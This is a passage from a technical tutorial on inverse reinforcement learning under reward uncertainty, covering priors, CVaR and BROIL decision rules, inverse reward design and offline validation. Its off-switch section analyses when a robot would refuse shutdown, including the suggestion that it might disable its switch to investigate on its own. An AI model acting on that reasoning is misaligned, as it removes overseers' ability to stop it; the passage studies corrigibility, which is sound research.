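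In the maze, we can fix the scale by requiring the two payoffs to be non-negative and sum to 1, which makes the true value of the right port 0.6. One mouse always turns right, and a second turns right only 60% of the time. Both have a limit of 0.1. The first mouse's limit requires the right port to be worth at least 0.47. If the right port is better, the second mouse wastes 40% of its runs, so its limit requires the port to be worth at most 0.67, an upper bound that the first mouse's perfect behaviour could not provide.

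Kim and colleagues prove that a collection of poor demonstrators can be enough to recover rewards that make the best policy optimal, if their constraints together rule out the alternatives. But the limits have to be correct. If the analyst declared a limit of 0.02 for the second mouse, the right port could be worth at most 0.56, which excludes the true value, and more runs from the same mice wouldn't restore it. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with loose values and checking performance on held-out data.

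### What a prior adds to the set

A feasible set gives no weights to its members, so a reward of 0 everywhere counts as much as a plausible one. A posterior does weight them. If two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ predict the same behaviour, though, the demonstrations multiply both by the same factor, and therefore

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} .$$

This holds for any number of demonstrations. If each of the four reward entries in the nest and feeder example has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the original reward is 2.5 times as probable as the shaped one. With a standard deviation of 5, it is 37 times as probable. Both ratios stay the same whatever the mouse does.

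A prior can still contain knowledge. Someone who knows that the feeder contains food, and that mice don't run for fun, has good reason to prefer the original reward. But a report of the posterior should attribute this preference to knowledge of mice, not to the demonstrations. Repeating the analysis with a different prior is a simple way to find the estimates that depend on the prior. If an estimate keeps changing with the prior as the data grow, the demonstrations don't determine it.

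### Reward spread and attitude to risk

Modelling rewards as random adds another ambiguity. If the expert maximises expected return, its demonstrations give information only about mean rewards. A risk-averse expert also responds to the spread of rewards, but its response depends on how risk-averse it is, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

For a normal reward with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the CVaR is $m - c\,\sigma$, where $c$ is 2.06 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Three quite different accounts of an option then give it the same value to the expert:

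| Reward | Judged by | Value of one visit | Value of ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | CVaR at 5% | −1.06 | 3.5 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2.59 | CVaR at 50% | −1.06 | 3.5 |
| Always −1.06 | Either | −1.06 | −10.6 |

From single choices, the analyst can't tell a very cautious expert facing a moderate gamble from a mildly cautious one facing a large gamble, or from either expert facing a certain loss. Ten independent visits would distinguish the certain loss, which becomes ten times worse, from the gambles, which both become attractive because good and bad draws partly cancel. The two gambles would still be indistinguishable, because for any number of visits the value depends on $c$ and $\sigma$ only through their product. Rewards with other shapes might distinguish them, but the answer would then depend on the assumed shape.

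Wu and colleagues fix the risk measure before each run of DistIRL, but this removes only one of the unknowns. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.52 also has a value of −1.06.

A gamble with known odds would separate the mouse's attitude to risk from the spread of payoffs. Suppose the mouse is indifferent between a certain payoff of 0.7 and a port whose payoff is known to be normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. Then the mouse values the port at $c = 0.8$ standard deviations below its mean, which matches the CVaR at about 50%. The analyst can use this $c$ to work out the spread of payoffs at other ports, if the mouse has the same attitude to risk everywhere and CVaR describes it correctly.

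### Inferring the attitude to risk

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, infer the expert's attitude to risk by assuming that the whole reward function is known. Their expert maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(Z)]$, where $Z$ is the undiscounted return and the utility $U$ is an increasing function. A linear $U$ makes the expert indifferent to risk, and a concave $U$, which flattens out at high returns, makes it cautious. The expert's choice can depend on what it has already earned. For example, they expect most people to be more willing to give up a certain €50 for a chance of €150 if they already have €1,000 in their wallet than if they have nothing. Standard IRL models can't represent this because they assume that the expert's choice depends only on the current state.

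Even when the reward is known, an expert's choices only narrow down the utility. Suppose an expert prefers a certain return of 1.2 to an even chance of 3 or nothing. With the scale fixed by $U(0) = 0$ and $U(3) = 3$, the choice shows that $U(1.2)$ is at least 1.5. This rules out indifference to risk, for which $U(1.2)$ would be 1.2, but it doesn't determine whether the expert would also prefer a certain 0.8 to the same gamble, since $U(0.8) = 1$ and $U(0.8) = 1.6$ are both consistent with the choice. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions in new environments and that demonstrations from several environments reduce it. In a deterministic environment, utility has no effect on behaviour, so demonstrations there contain no information about utility.

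They describe learning the reward and the utility together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it open. It is hard because either could explain the same choice. A mouse that prefers a certain 1.2 ml of juice to an even chance of 3 ml may dislike risk, or it may simply enjoy the third millilitre less than the first. Risk-aware IRL methods from 2018 onwards don't resolve this either. As Wu and colleagues observe, they learn policies that account for risk but don't infer a random reward.

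### Confident and wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the analyst's model of the expert is correct. Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and leave the consequences to future work. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since studied those consequences, and Lazzati and Metelli cite that work when warning that a wrong model can seriously affect how well an inferred reward explains and predicts behaviour.

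The maze shows how this can happen. An analyst has 10,000 recorded runs and knows that the left port is worth 1. The analyst assumes that $\beta = 5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the mouse cares only about expected return. The right port's true mean payoff is 1.5. Each row of the table gives the 95% interval for that payoff, under a wide prior, if the mouse differs from the model in one respect.

| The mouse in fact | Share of right turns | 95% interval for the right port |
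|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 83% | 1.49 to 1.51 |
| Has $\beta = 2.5$ | 69% | 1.30 to 1.32 |
| Has $\gamma = 0.7$ | 54% | 1.14 to 1.16 |
| Judges a payoff with standard deviation 1 by its CVaR at 50% | 16% | 0.69 to 0.72 |

All four intervals are narrow, but only the first contains the true value. As the log grows, the posterior concentrates on the payoff whose predictions come closest to the recorded turns. Its width depends mainly on the number of runs and does not account for the model being wrong. In the last row, the error reverses the ranking of the ports, so a learner maximizing mean payoff would choose the worse one.

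Testing the model on held-out runs from the same maze wouldn't reveal the mistake, because in every row some payoff reproduces the share of right turns exactly. A second maze could reveal it. If the right port were two moves away, an analyst with the wrong discount factor would predict right turns in 67% of runs, but the mouse would turn right in 85%. No reward would then fit both mazes under the assumed model, which is a sign that the model is wrong.

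More demonstrators don't necessarily help. In a gridworld with 20 portals, Kim and colleagues gave each demonstrator knowledge of just one portal and compared their feasible-set method with maximum entropy IRL. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under each learned reward, so an error of 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the feasible-set method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of maximum entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including the mistakes they share.

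A small language model that learned to call arithmetic tools gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one tool. The reward from maximum entropy IRL ranked the best answer above a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, below the 50% that a constant reward would achieve. The feasible-set method did so 70% of the time. In the gridworld, however, the maximum entropy method was limited to $\beta = 1$ for every demonstrator, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with $\beta$ estimated from the data.

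## Choosing a policy while the reward remains in doubt

When the demonstrations leave several reward functions plausible, the learner needs a decision rule to compare policies. The rule combines each policy's results under all the candidate rewards into a single score.

### Three candidate rewards and two policies

Suppose the posterior contains three reward functions, and a robot can follow either of two policies. Policy 1 is a short cut over unfamiliar ground, and policy 2 is the long way round. The table gives each policy's expected return.

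| Reward function | Posterior probability | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 0.1 | −20 | 4 |

Policy 1 has a mean of $0.6 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7.6$, and policy 2 has a mean of 5.8. The CVaR at 20% averages over the worst fifth of the probability, which is all of C and a third of B, so policy 1 scores $(0.1 \times -20 + 0.1 \times 8)/0.2 = -6$ and policy 2 scores 5.

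Regret is how much less a policy returns than the best available policy under the same reward function. For example, under reward function A, policy 2 returns 6 and the best available policy returns 12, so policy 2 has a regret of 6.

| Rule | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under the most probable reward | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean return | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1 |
| CVaR at 20% | −6 | 5 | 2 |
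| Worst case | −20 | 4 | 2 |
| Largest regret | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean regret | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1 |

Policy 2 has the higher CVaR at every $\alpha$ below 0.7, so a cautious analyst's exact choice of $\alpha$ matters little here. The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so it would still choose policy 2 if C had a probability of one in a million. It also works badly with MCMC samples because, if the posterior has no lower limit, the worst sampled reward keeps getting worse as the sampler runs.

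A robot can also choose between the two policies at random. If it follows policy 1 in one run out of five, its largest regret falls to 4.8, lower than with either policy alone.

If the robot could learn the true reward before choosing, it would follow policy 1 under A or B and policy 2 under C, for a mean return of $7.2 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 10$. Its best mean return without that knowledge is 7.6, so learning the true reward first would add 2.4. This gain equals policy 1's mean regret, which is the average return lost by not knowing the reward.

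### Why averaging the reward function discards the doubt

A simple way to use a posterior is to average its reward functions and plan for the result. Let $u_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is the sum of these visits multiplied by their rewards, so

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s,a)].$$

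The left side is the policy's mean score across the posterior, and the right side is its score under the average reward function. Planning for the average reward is therefore equivalent to using the mean rule. The rule would rate policy 1 the same if that policy returned 7.6 under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that planning this way ignores the uncertainty that the inference was meant to provide.

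The equation assumes that doubt about the reward is independent of doubt about the transitions. In the earlier example of the unreliable door, the inferred payoff depended on how often the door jammed, and turning right returned 1.215 in both cases. If the cases are equally likely, averaging the payoff and the door's reliability separately gives 1.23 instead of 1.215. The equation also assumes that the learner finds out nothing more about the reward while it can still change its behaviour.

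### Scores that depend on a zero point

Demonstrations do not determine the zero point of each candidate reward, because adding a constant to every policy's return does not change the demonstrator's choices. But CVaR across reward functions depends on that zero point. If C is replaced with an equivalent reward function that adds 30 to every return, policy 1 returns 10 under C and policy 2 returns 34, so policy 2 is still ahead by 24. Both means rise by 3. However, the CVaR at 20% is now 8 for policy 1 and 6 for policy 2, so the cautious rule now selects policy 1 instead of policy 2.

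Regret avoids this problem because it compares policies under the same reward function, so the constant cancels. It is expensive to compute, since it requires the best policy for every sampled reward. A cheaper option is to subtract the return of one fixed policy, such as the expert's. The constant still cancels, but the choice of reference can decide the result:

- If policy 2 is the reference, policy 1 scores 6, 2 and −24 relative to it. Its CVaR is −11, while policy 2 scores 0 by definition, so the rule keeps policy 2.
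- If policy 1 is the reference, policy 2 scores −6, −2 and 24. Its CVaR is −6, so the same rule keeps policy 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the extreme case, a worst-case planner that abandons the reference only if the alternative is better under every sampled reward. They tested three reference points in a gridworld: the starting state, the average features of the training behaviour, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. The average training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

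Neither regret nor a reference policy removes the dependence on scale. If C's rewards were a tenth as large, policy 1's regret under C would be 2.4 instead of 24, and its largest regret would be lower than policy 2's. The mean rule also depends on scale. If C's rewards were ten times as large, policy 1's mean would be −10.4 and policy 2's would be 9.4, so the rule would select policy 2.

A known $\beta$ fixes the scale of the reward in the Boltzmann model. Kim and colleagues instead require all rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. Any such convention makes policy scores comparable across candidate rewards, but it is also an assumption about how much the choice of policy matters under each candidate.

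### Doubt about the reward and luck under one reward

The scores above use expected returns, so they ignore how much returns vary by chance. Suppose policy 1 always earns its expected return under each reward function, while policy 2 earns either 12 more or 12 less than its expected return, with equal probability. Policy 2 then returns 18 or −6 under A and B, and 16 or −8 under C. The table applies CVaR at 20% in four ways.

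| Where CVaR applies | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Across reward functions, using expected returns | −6 | 5 |
| Across outcomes under each reward, then averaged | 7.6 | −6.2 |
| Across all outcomes pooled | −6 | −6.5 |
| Across outcomes under each reward, then across rewards | −6 | −7 |

Pooling takes the tail of the combined distribution, which includes both doubt about the reward and luck. The last row applies CVaR twice, so the analyst can set separate levels of caution for the reward and for luck.

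The right choice depends partly on how often the policy will run. Over thousands of runs, random variation in returns averages out, but a mistake about the reward affects every run. So CVaR across reward functions is a reasonable choice for a delivery robot that repeats a route daily. For a single risky operation, pooling both kinds of uncertainty makes more sense because the person affected gets only one outcome.

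DistIRL's CVaR, by contrast, covers outcomes under a single reward law. It provides no protection if that law is wrong.

### BROIL: trading the mean against the tail

Brown and colleagues designed BROIL (Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning) in 2020 as a compromise between the mean and worst-case rules. It solves

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

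where $\psi$ is the policy's expected return or its lead over the expert's. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the mean rule, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is pure CVaR. In the three-reward example, BROIL prefers policy 1 only if $\lambda$ is above 0.86.

For a finite MDP with known transitions, expected returns are linear in the visit counts $u_\pi(s,a)$. CVaR can also be written with linear constraints, so the problem becomes a linear programme, for which fast solvers exist. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

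"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" first applies BROIL to a machine that becomes riskier as it ages. Repairs are expensive, but the cost of doing nothing is uncertain and occasionally very high. With 2,000 sampled cost functions, the policy that optimized only expected return never repaired the machine. The policy that optimized only CVaR always repaired it in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two before that. Policies that balanced the two objectives gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR.

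Randomising between actions hedges against uncertainty about the reward function, but a single run can still have a low return. Suppose one action returns 10 under reward X and 0 under reward Y, and another does the reverse. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected return of 5 under both rewards, so the CVaR of expected return across reward functions is 5, although each run still returns either 10 or 0.

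Another test used a single demonstration that kept to white cells and avoided red ones. The pure CVaR policy, starting from a part of the map the demonstration never visited, took a short cut through a red cell because white cells might carry a penalty too. When BROIL scored each policy relative to the demonstration, it avoided all red cells at $\lambda = 0$. Both versions did better than a worst-case method and maximum entropy IRL, but Brown and colleagues measured this with the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for.

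The linear programme doesn't work for continuous states or unknown transitions. In 2021, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* replaced it with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by small steps:

1. Run the current policy and score the same trajectories under every sampled reward function.
2. Find the threshold below which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those scores lies.
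3. Give reward functions in the tail extra weight, and adjust the policy to do better under the weighted mixture.

At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, an update to policy 1 should weight A, B and C by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so C's weight is three times its probability. The published formula differs slightly because it counts the reward function at the threshold in full. In this example, it would give B three times its correct share of the tail, but the error is negligible with many samples.

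In one experiment, a robot had to learn from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations that it should collect litter and stay out of a grey border. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode. A method that optimised the mean of the same kind of posterior over rewards collected 1.6, because the mean reward valued staying in the white area about as much as picking up litter. Some of the sampled rewards penalised white, so a cautious policy couldn't rely on staying there. A risk-averse method that considered only chance variation under one learned reward collected 1.1.

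These results favour hedging, but PG-BROIL's reported score is for the best value of $\lambda$, 0.8, which an offline analyst couldn't identify without true rewards. PG-BROIL also has to run each new policy in the environment, so using it offline would require a learned model of the environment.

Optimising for caution alone ($\lambda = 0$) was also hard. In a navigation task, rough ground had an average reward of 5 but a 5% chance of a reward of −500. The policy trained at $\lambda = 0$ had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at 0.2. The researchers suspect this happened because the CVaR gradient cuts off abruptly, ignoring every reward function outside the tail.

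### Mean and CVaR policies in 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the mean rule and CVaR in the 100 random gridworlds they had used to test QVIRL's posterior. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the truly optimal policy scores 100. The last two columns show how each policy performs under ValueWalk's reference posterior, with CVaR at 10%.

| Policy | True reward | Posterior mean | Posterior CVaR |
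|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

Optimising for CVaR improved QVIRL's tail by 0.7, less than the standard errors of about 3 to 4, and lowered its posterior mean by 16.8. ValueWalk's tail improved by 2.2 and its mean fell by 4.4. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less well than the mean. Optimising for CVaR helped AVRIL greatly, although its policies remained poor. AVRIL's mean rose from 5.4 to 27.1, which contradicts the paper's claim that a better tail lowered every method's mean return.

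The truly optimal policy had a CVaR of −4.1, worse than AVRIL's cautious policy. Bajgar and colleagues explain that the posterior allows for negative rewards in many of the states the expert never visited, and the optimal policy does not avoid those states. The posterior isn't necessarily wrong, because the optimal policy relies on information about the true reward that the demonstrations didn't provide. But anyone who required a high CVaR would reject the best policy available.

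The posterior also overestimated how well the mean policies would perform. It predicted 112.1 for ValueWalk's policy, which scored 75.4 under the true reward. One possible cause is that the generator ended the run at every state in the top tenth of rewards, while the prior treated those states like any others. The posterior therefore allowed for very rewarding states where an agent could stay indefinitely. Rescaling the returns in each world may also have contributed.

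In a smaller example, Bajgar and colleagues used the mean minus two standard deviations as a cautious score. A route across one unfamiliar tile had a mean value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for a detour, but its cautious score was 2.7, and the cautious rule chose the detour. This score is easy to compute but can rank policies unreasonably. A policy that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean and standard deviation of 5, so it scores −5 and ranks below a policy that always returns −1, even though it never returns less than 0. CVaR never ranks a policy above one that does better under every reward function.

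### Asking for another demonstration

Active learning reduces uncertainty about the reward by choosing which demonstration to request next. It is not strictly offline, but an offline analyst can use the same calculations to decide whether to collect more data before using a policy.

Not every question is equally useful. Suppose the analyst of the three-reward example can ask only one question with a yes or no answer:

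- "Is it A?" provides 0.97 bits of information, and the best choices afterwards have a mean return of 9.4, a gain of 1.8.
- "Is it C?" provides only 0.47 bits, but raises the mean return to 10, a gain of 2.4.

The question about C is better because policy 1 is the right choice under both A and B, so distinguishing A from B would not change the choice of policy. The value of an answer also depends on the decision rule. Asking about C would raise the best CVaR at 20% from 5 to 6 but leave the best worst-case value at 4.

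Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with two rules for choosing the state where the expert should start its next demonstration. Reward EIG selects the state with the largest expected information gain about the reward. ActiveVaR, from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is meant to reduce the risk of high regret.

In the gridworlds, the learner could request up to 30 five-step demonstrations. With Reward EIG, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. AVRIL's narrow posterior gives little indication of where another demonstration would help, so overconfidence can keep the learner from collecting the data that would correct that overconfidence.

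In the simulated moon landing, QVIRL began with one trajectory and chose which of 100 starting states to request ten-step demonstrations from. Both rules did much better than choosing at random. ValueWalk is too slow to provide a reference posterior for this test, so the results show that the requests were useful but not how close they came to the best ones.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

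Some archives contain a reward function that a designer once wrote for the task. Inverse reward design treats it as a clue to what the designer wanted, not as the true reward. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the probability that a designer with true reward $r$ writes the proxy $\tilde r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\xi)\,\mid\,\tilde r]},$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory that the proxy produces in the training environment and $r(\xi)$ is its true return. Designers therefore tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. One approximation treats the proxy's training behaviour as a set of $\beta$ expert demonstrations and runs ordinary IRL on them.

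Suppose a designer scores grass and dirt but never considers lava. The training maps contain no lava, so every possible reward for lava predicts the same behaviour on those maps, and the posterior over lava's reward stays at the prior. On a new map with lava, a robot that follows the designer's proxy reward literally may drive across the lava, whereas one that plans cautiously with the posterior goes around it.

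In the experiments, cautious planning reduced the share of runs that entered lava, even when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no feature that identified lava. All methods did worse when the designer had scored the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the goal.

The robot planned better when it assumed the worst sampled reward at each step instead of once for the whole route. The per-step method is more pessimistic. If red tiles score −5 under one reward and blue tiles score −5 under another, a route with one of each scores −5 under the single worst reward but −10 when the worst can change at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the per-step method helped because the whole-route calculation needs one reward that penalises every dangerous terrain, and their finite sample may not have included one.

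Inverse reward design fits an offline project better than active learning does because it doesn't need a designer available to answer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) combines the two approaches. It builds on the inverse reward design model and requires only a prior over true rewards and a workable approximation to the posterior.

### Deferring to a person

A robot can also leave the final decision to someone who knows more. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act, switch itself off for a return of 0, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

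Suppose the action is policy 1. Acting immediately has a mean return of 7.6. A person who knows the true reward and always decides correctly would allow the action under A and B and stop it under C. Waiting for this person's decision therefore has a mean return of $0.6 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 8 = 9.6$, which is 2 more than acting immediately. Under the CVaR rule at 20%, waiting scores 4, compared with −6 for acting and 0 for switching off.

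The gain depends on the robot's uncertainty. In the table, A is always twice as probable as B, while the probability of C varies. The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability and gives the value above which the robot, by its own estimate, does better to act alone.

| Robot's probability for C | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Highest acceptable error rate |
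|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its reward has nothing to learn from the person and loses by waiting if the person ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $h(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, the gain from deferring is

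$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[h'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

where a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. The second is what corrections would cost if they were random. With $\mu = 1$ and a perfect judge, the gain is 0.76 at $\sigma = 3$, 0.08 at $\sigma = 1$ and almost 0 at $\sigma = 0.1$.

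A wrong model can remove the reason to defer just as certainty does. If the true reward is C but the posterior leaves it out, the robot expects no benefit from waiting and treats any attempt to stop it as human error. This could happen with the maze intervals, which were narrow but false because the analyst had assumed the wrong discount factor or $\beta$, and more recordings of the same kind would make it worse. A wrong model of the person can also remove the reason to defer. Even a robot that assigns C its correct probability of 0.1 would refuse to wait if it believed that a person who never makes mistakes was wrong 20% of the time.

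A robot is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. Their analysis covers one decision and one source of information. If the robot could learn about the reward from other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

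*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a person and an AI system who each see only part of the situation. The system can always defer to a rational person who is fully informed, but when both have only partial information, simple attempts to encourage deference may reduce it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires a safe agent to pursue its objectives effectively without blocking or triggering its shutdown mechanism.

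Deferring requires no new data during training, so it is compatible with offline IRL. But it needs someone to be available when the policy runs, and that person has to recognise a bad action in time.

### What caution costs

In the three-reward example, policy 2 lowers mean return by 1.8 and raises CVaR by 11. If the true reward is A, the most likely case, it earns only half the possible return on every run. An analyst can calculate this trade-off for a range of $\lambda$ values using only the posterior and a model of the transitions. The people affected by the policy can then choose between concrete options, although the figures are only as reliable as the posterior.

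The cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would go around a pot of gold as well as lava. Brown and colleagues describe a similar problem with a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Adding uncertainty to make a robot more willing to defer also makes it less useful. In the off-switch game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

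A cautious robot with a wide prior may not move at all. Suppose standing still returns 0 and the return of an unfamiliar action has a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the action's CVaR is $1 - 2.06\sigma$, so the robot will try it only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.49. Demonstrations can't reduce $\sigma$ for actions they contain no information about, so whether the robot tries those actions depends on the $\sigma$ that the analyst chose.

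QVIRL's initial prior for the moon landing had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 50. A move the model had learned nothing about would have a CVaR of −104 at that level, slightly worse than the 100-point penalty for crashing. With a narrower prior, the lander would move more readily, but the prior would also rule out large penalties that nobody has checked for.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe fallback. Assigning it a return of 0 is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but not for a car in a motorway lane or a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. In those cases the reward for doing nothing is also uncertain, so the analyst has to score it under the same sampled reward functions as every other policy.

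## Checking the result with recorded data alone

A cautious decision rule guards against the uncertainty represented in the posterior, but not against errors in the posterior itself. Without trial runs, an analyst has to use the recorded data to check for such errors. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the expert's and how far the inferred reward is from the true one. Demonstrations show the expert's behaviour but contain no rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about the reward.

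### Predicting held-out actions

The simplest check is to set aside some demonstrations before training and measure the probability the learner assigns to the actions in them. The usual score is the average log-probability, which is 0 for perfect prediction and −0.69 for a learner that gives every recorded action a probability of one half. The analyst should set aside whole trajectories rather than single steps, because neighbouring steps are often so alike that a learner could predict a missing step by memorising the ones around it.

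This check detects overfitting. In moon-landing and motorway simulations, Bajgar and colleagues found that the methods they compared with QVIRL overfitted at first, when demonstrations were few.

However, the score weights every step equally, while the return may depend on only a few. Suppose each run through a maze has 49 steps along corridors and one turn at a junction. Learner A gives the recorded action a probability of 0.99 in the corridors and 0.2 at the junction. Learner B gives it 0.9 in the corridors, where it sometimes pauses, and 0.95 at the junction. The log-probability of a whole run is −2.1 for A and −5.2 for B. A has the better score, although it takes the wrong turn in four runs out of five.

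Something similar may have happened when Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on two Atari games, with only the screen images as input. Each method learned from 20 demonstrations by a near-optimal Boltzmann-rational player, then predicted the actions in five more. One of the methods, IQ-Learn, learns a single Q-function and doesn't estimate uncertainty. In Pong, the return is points won minus points lost, so the best possible is 21.

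| Method | Pong: return | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: return | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

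In Pong, AVRIL has a better log-likelihood than IQ-Learn, yet it loses on average, while IQ-Learn concedes about one point per game. The log-likelihoods differ by 3.64, with a combined standard error of about 4.4, so AVRIL may not really predict better. Its average return is 25.2 lower, with a standard error of 9.7. Someone choosing between the methods by likelihood alone would not have known that AVRIL played badly.

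QVIRL and IQ-Learn have almost the same return in Pong, but their likelihoods differ by more than four standard errors. Part of this difference probably comes from the formulas, because QVIRL averages its predictions over uncertain Q-values and the other methods don't. Suppose two learners both estimate that one action's Q-value is 10 higher than another's, with $\beta = 1$, and the expert takes the lower-valued action. Both learners would choose the same action themselves, but a learner that is certain of its estimate gets a log-likelihood of −10 on that step, while one whose estimate has a standard deviation of 10 gets −1.9 under QVIRL's formula.

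The scores should also be compared with uniform guessing. If they are averages per action, as they appear to be, choosing uniformly among Pong's six actions would score −1.79, better than any of the four methods. This is probably because the choice of action hardly matters for much of a rally. A Boltzmann-rational player then acts almost at random, while a confident learner gives some of the player's actions a tiny probability. The standard errors measure variation between training runs, so they probably don't include the variation that comes from which five trajectories Bajgar and colleagues held out.

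### Simulating the recordings

A posterior predictive check compares the real recordings with simulated ones. The analyst draws a reward function from the posterior, simulates an expert with that reward, and calculates a summary statistic from the resulting log. The analyst repeats this many times, and the real log's statistic should lie well within the range of the simulated ones.

Suppose a mouse turned right in 80 of 100 runs through a maze. The share of right turns is a poor summary for checking the model, because fitting the model has already matched it. The number of switches between right and left is more informative. In random order, 80 right turns and 20 left turns would give 32 switches on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If all 20 left turns came in the first 20 runs, the real log has only one switch, probably because the mouse was still learning the maze, which the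 model doesn't allow for.

The check can also test the learner's action probabilities. Real recordings show the expert's choices but not its action probabilities, so an analyst has to group steps where the learner's probabilities are similar. For example, in steps where the learner gives its most probable action a probability near 0.75, the expert should take that action about 75% of the time. With 50 such steps, the standard error is 6 percentage points, so the check would detect only large errors.

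A posterior predictive check can't detect a wrong assumption about the expert if a wrong reward compensates for it, as in the single maze. If the archive includes a change in the environment, such as a port that moved, holding out every run recorded after the change makes the check stronger.

### Inventing experts with known rewards

Recordings can't show how often a 90% interval contains the true reward, but an analyst can estimate this by simulating experts whose rewards are known. The analyst draws a reward from the prior, simulates as many demonstrations as the real dataset contains, runs the whole inference on them, and checks whether the interval contains the drawn reward. The test on 100 random gridworlds that showed AVRIL's intervals to be too narrow was of this kind.

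Testing the method on synthetic datasets reveals programming errors and approximations that understate uncertainty. One hundred datasets are enough to detect serious problems. If the 90% intervals for a single payoff are correct, they will contain the true value in 84 to 96 of the datasets about 95% of the time. Repeating the test with more demonstrations shows whether the intervals narrow as they should.

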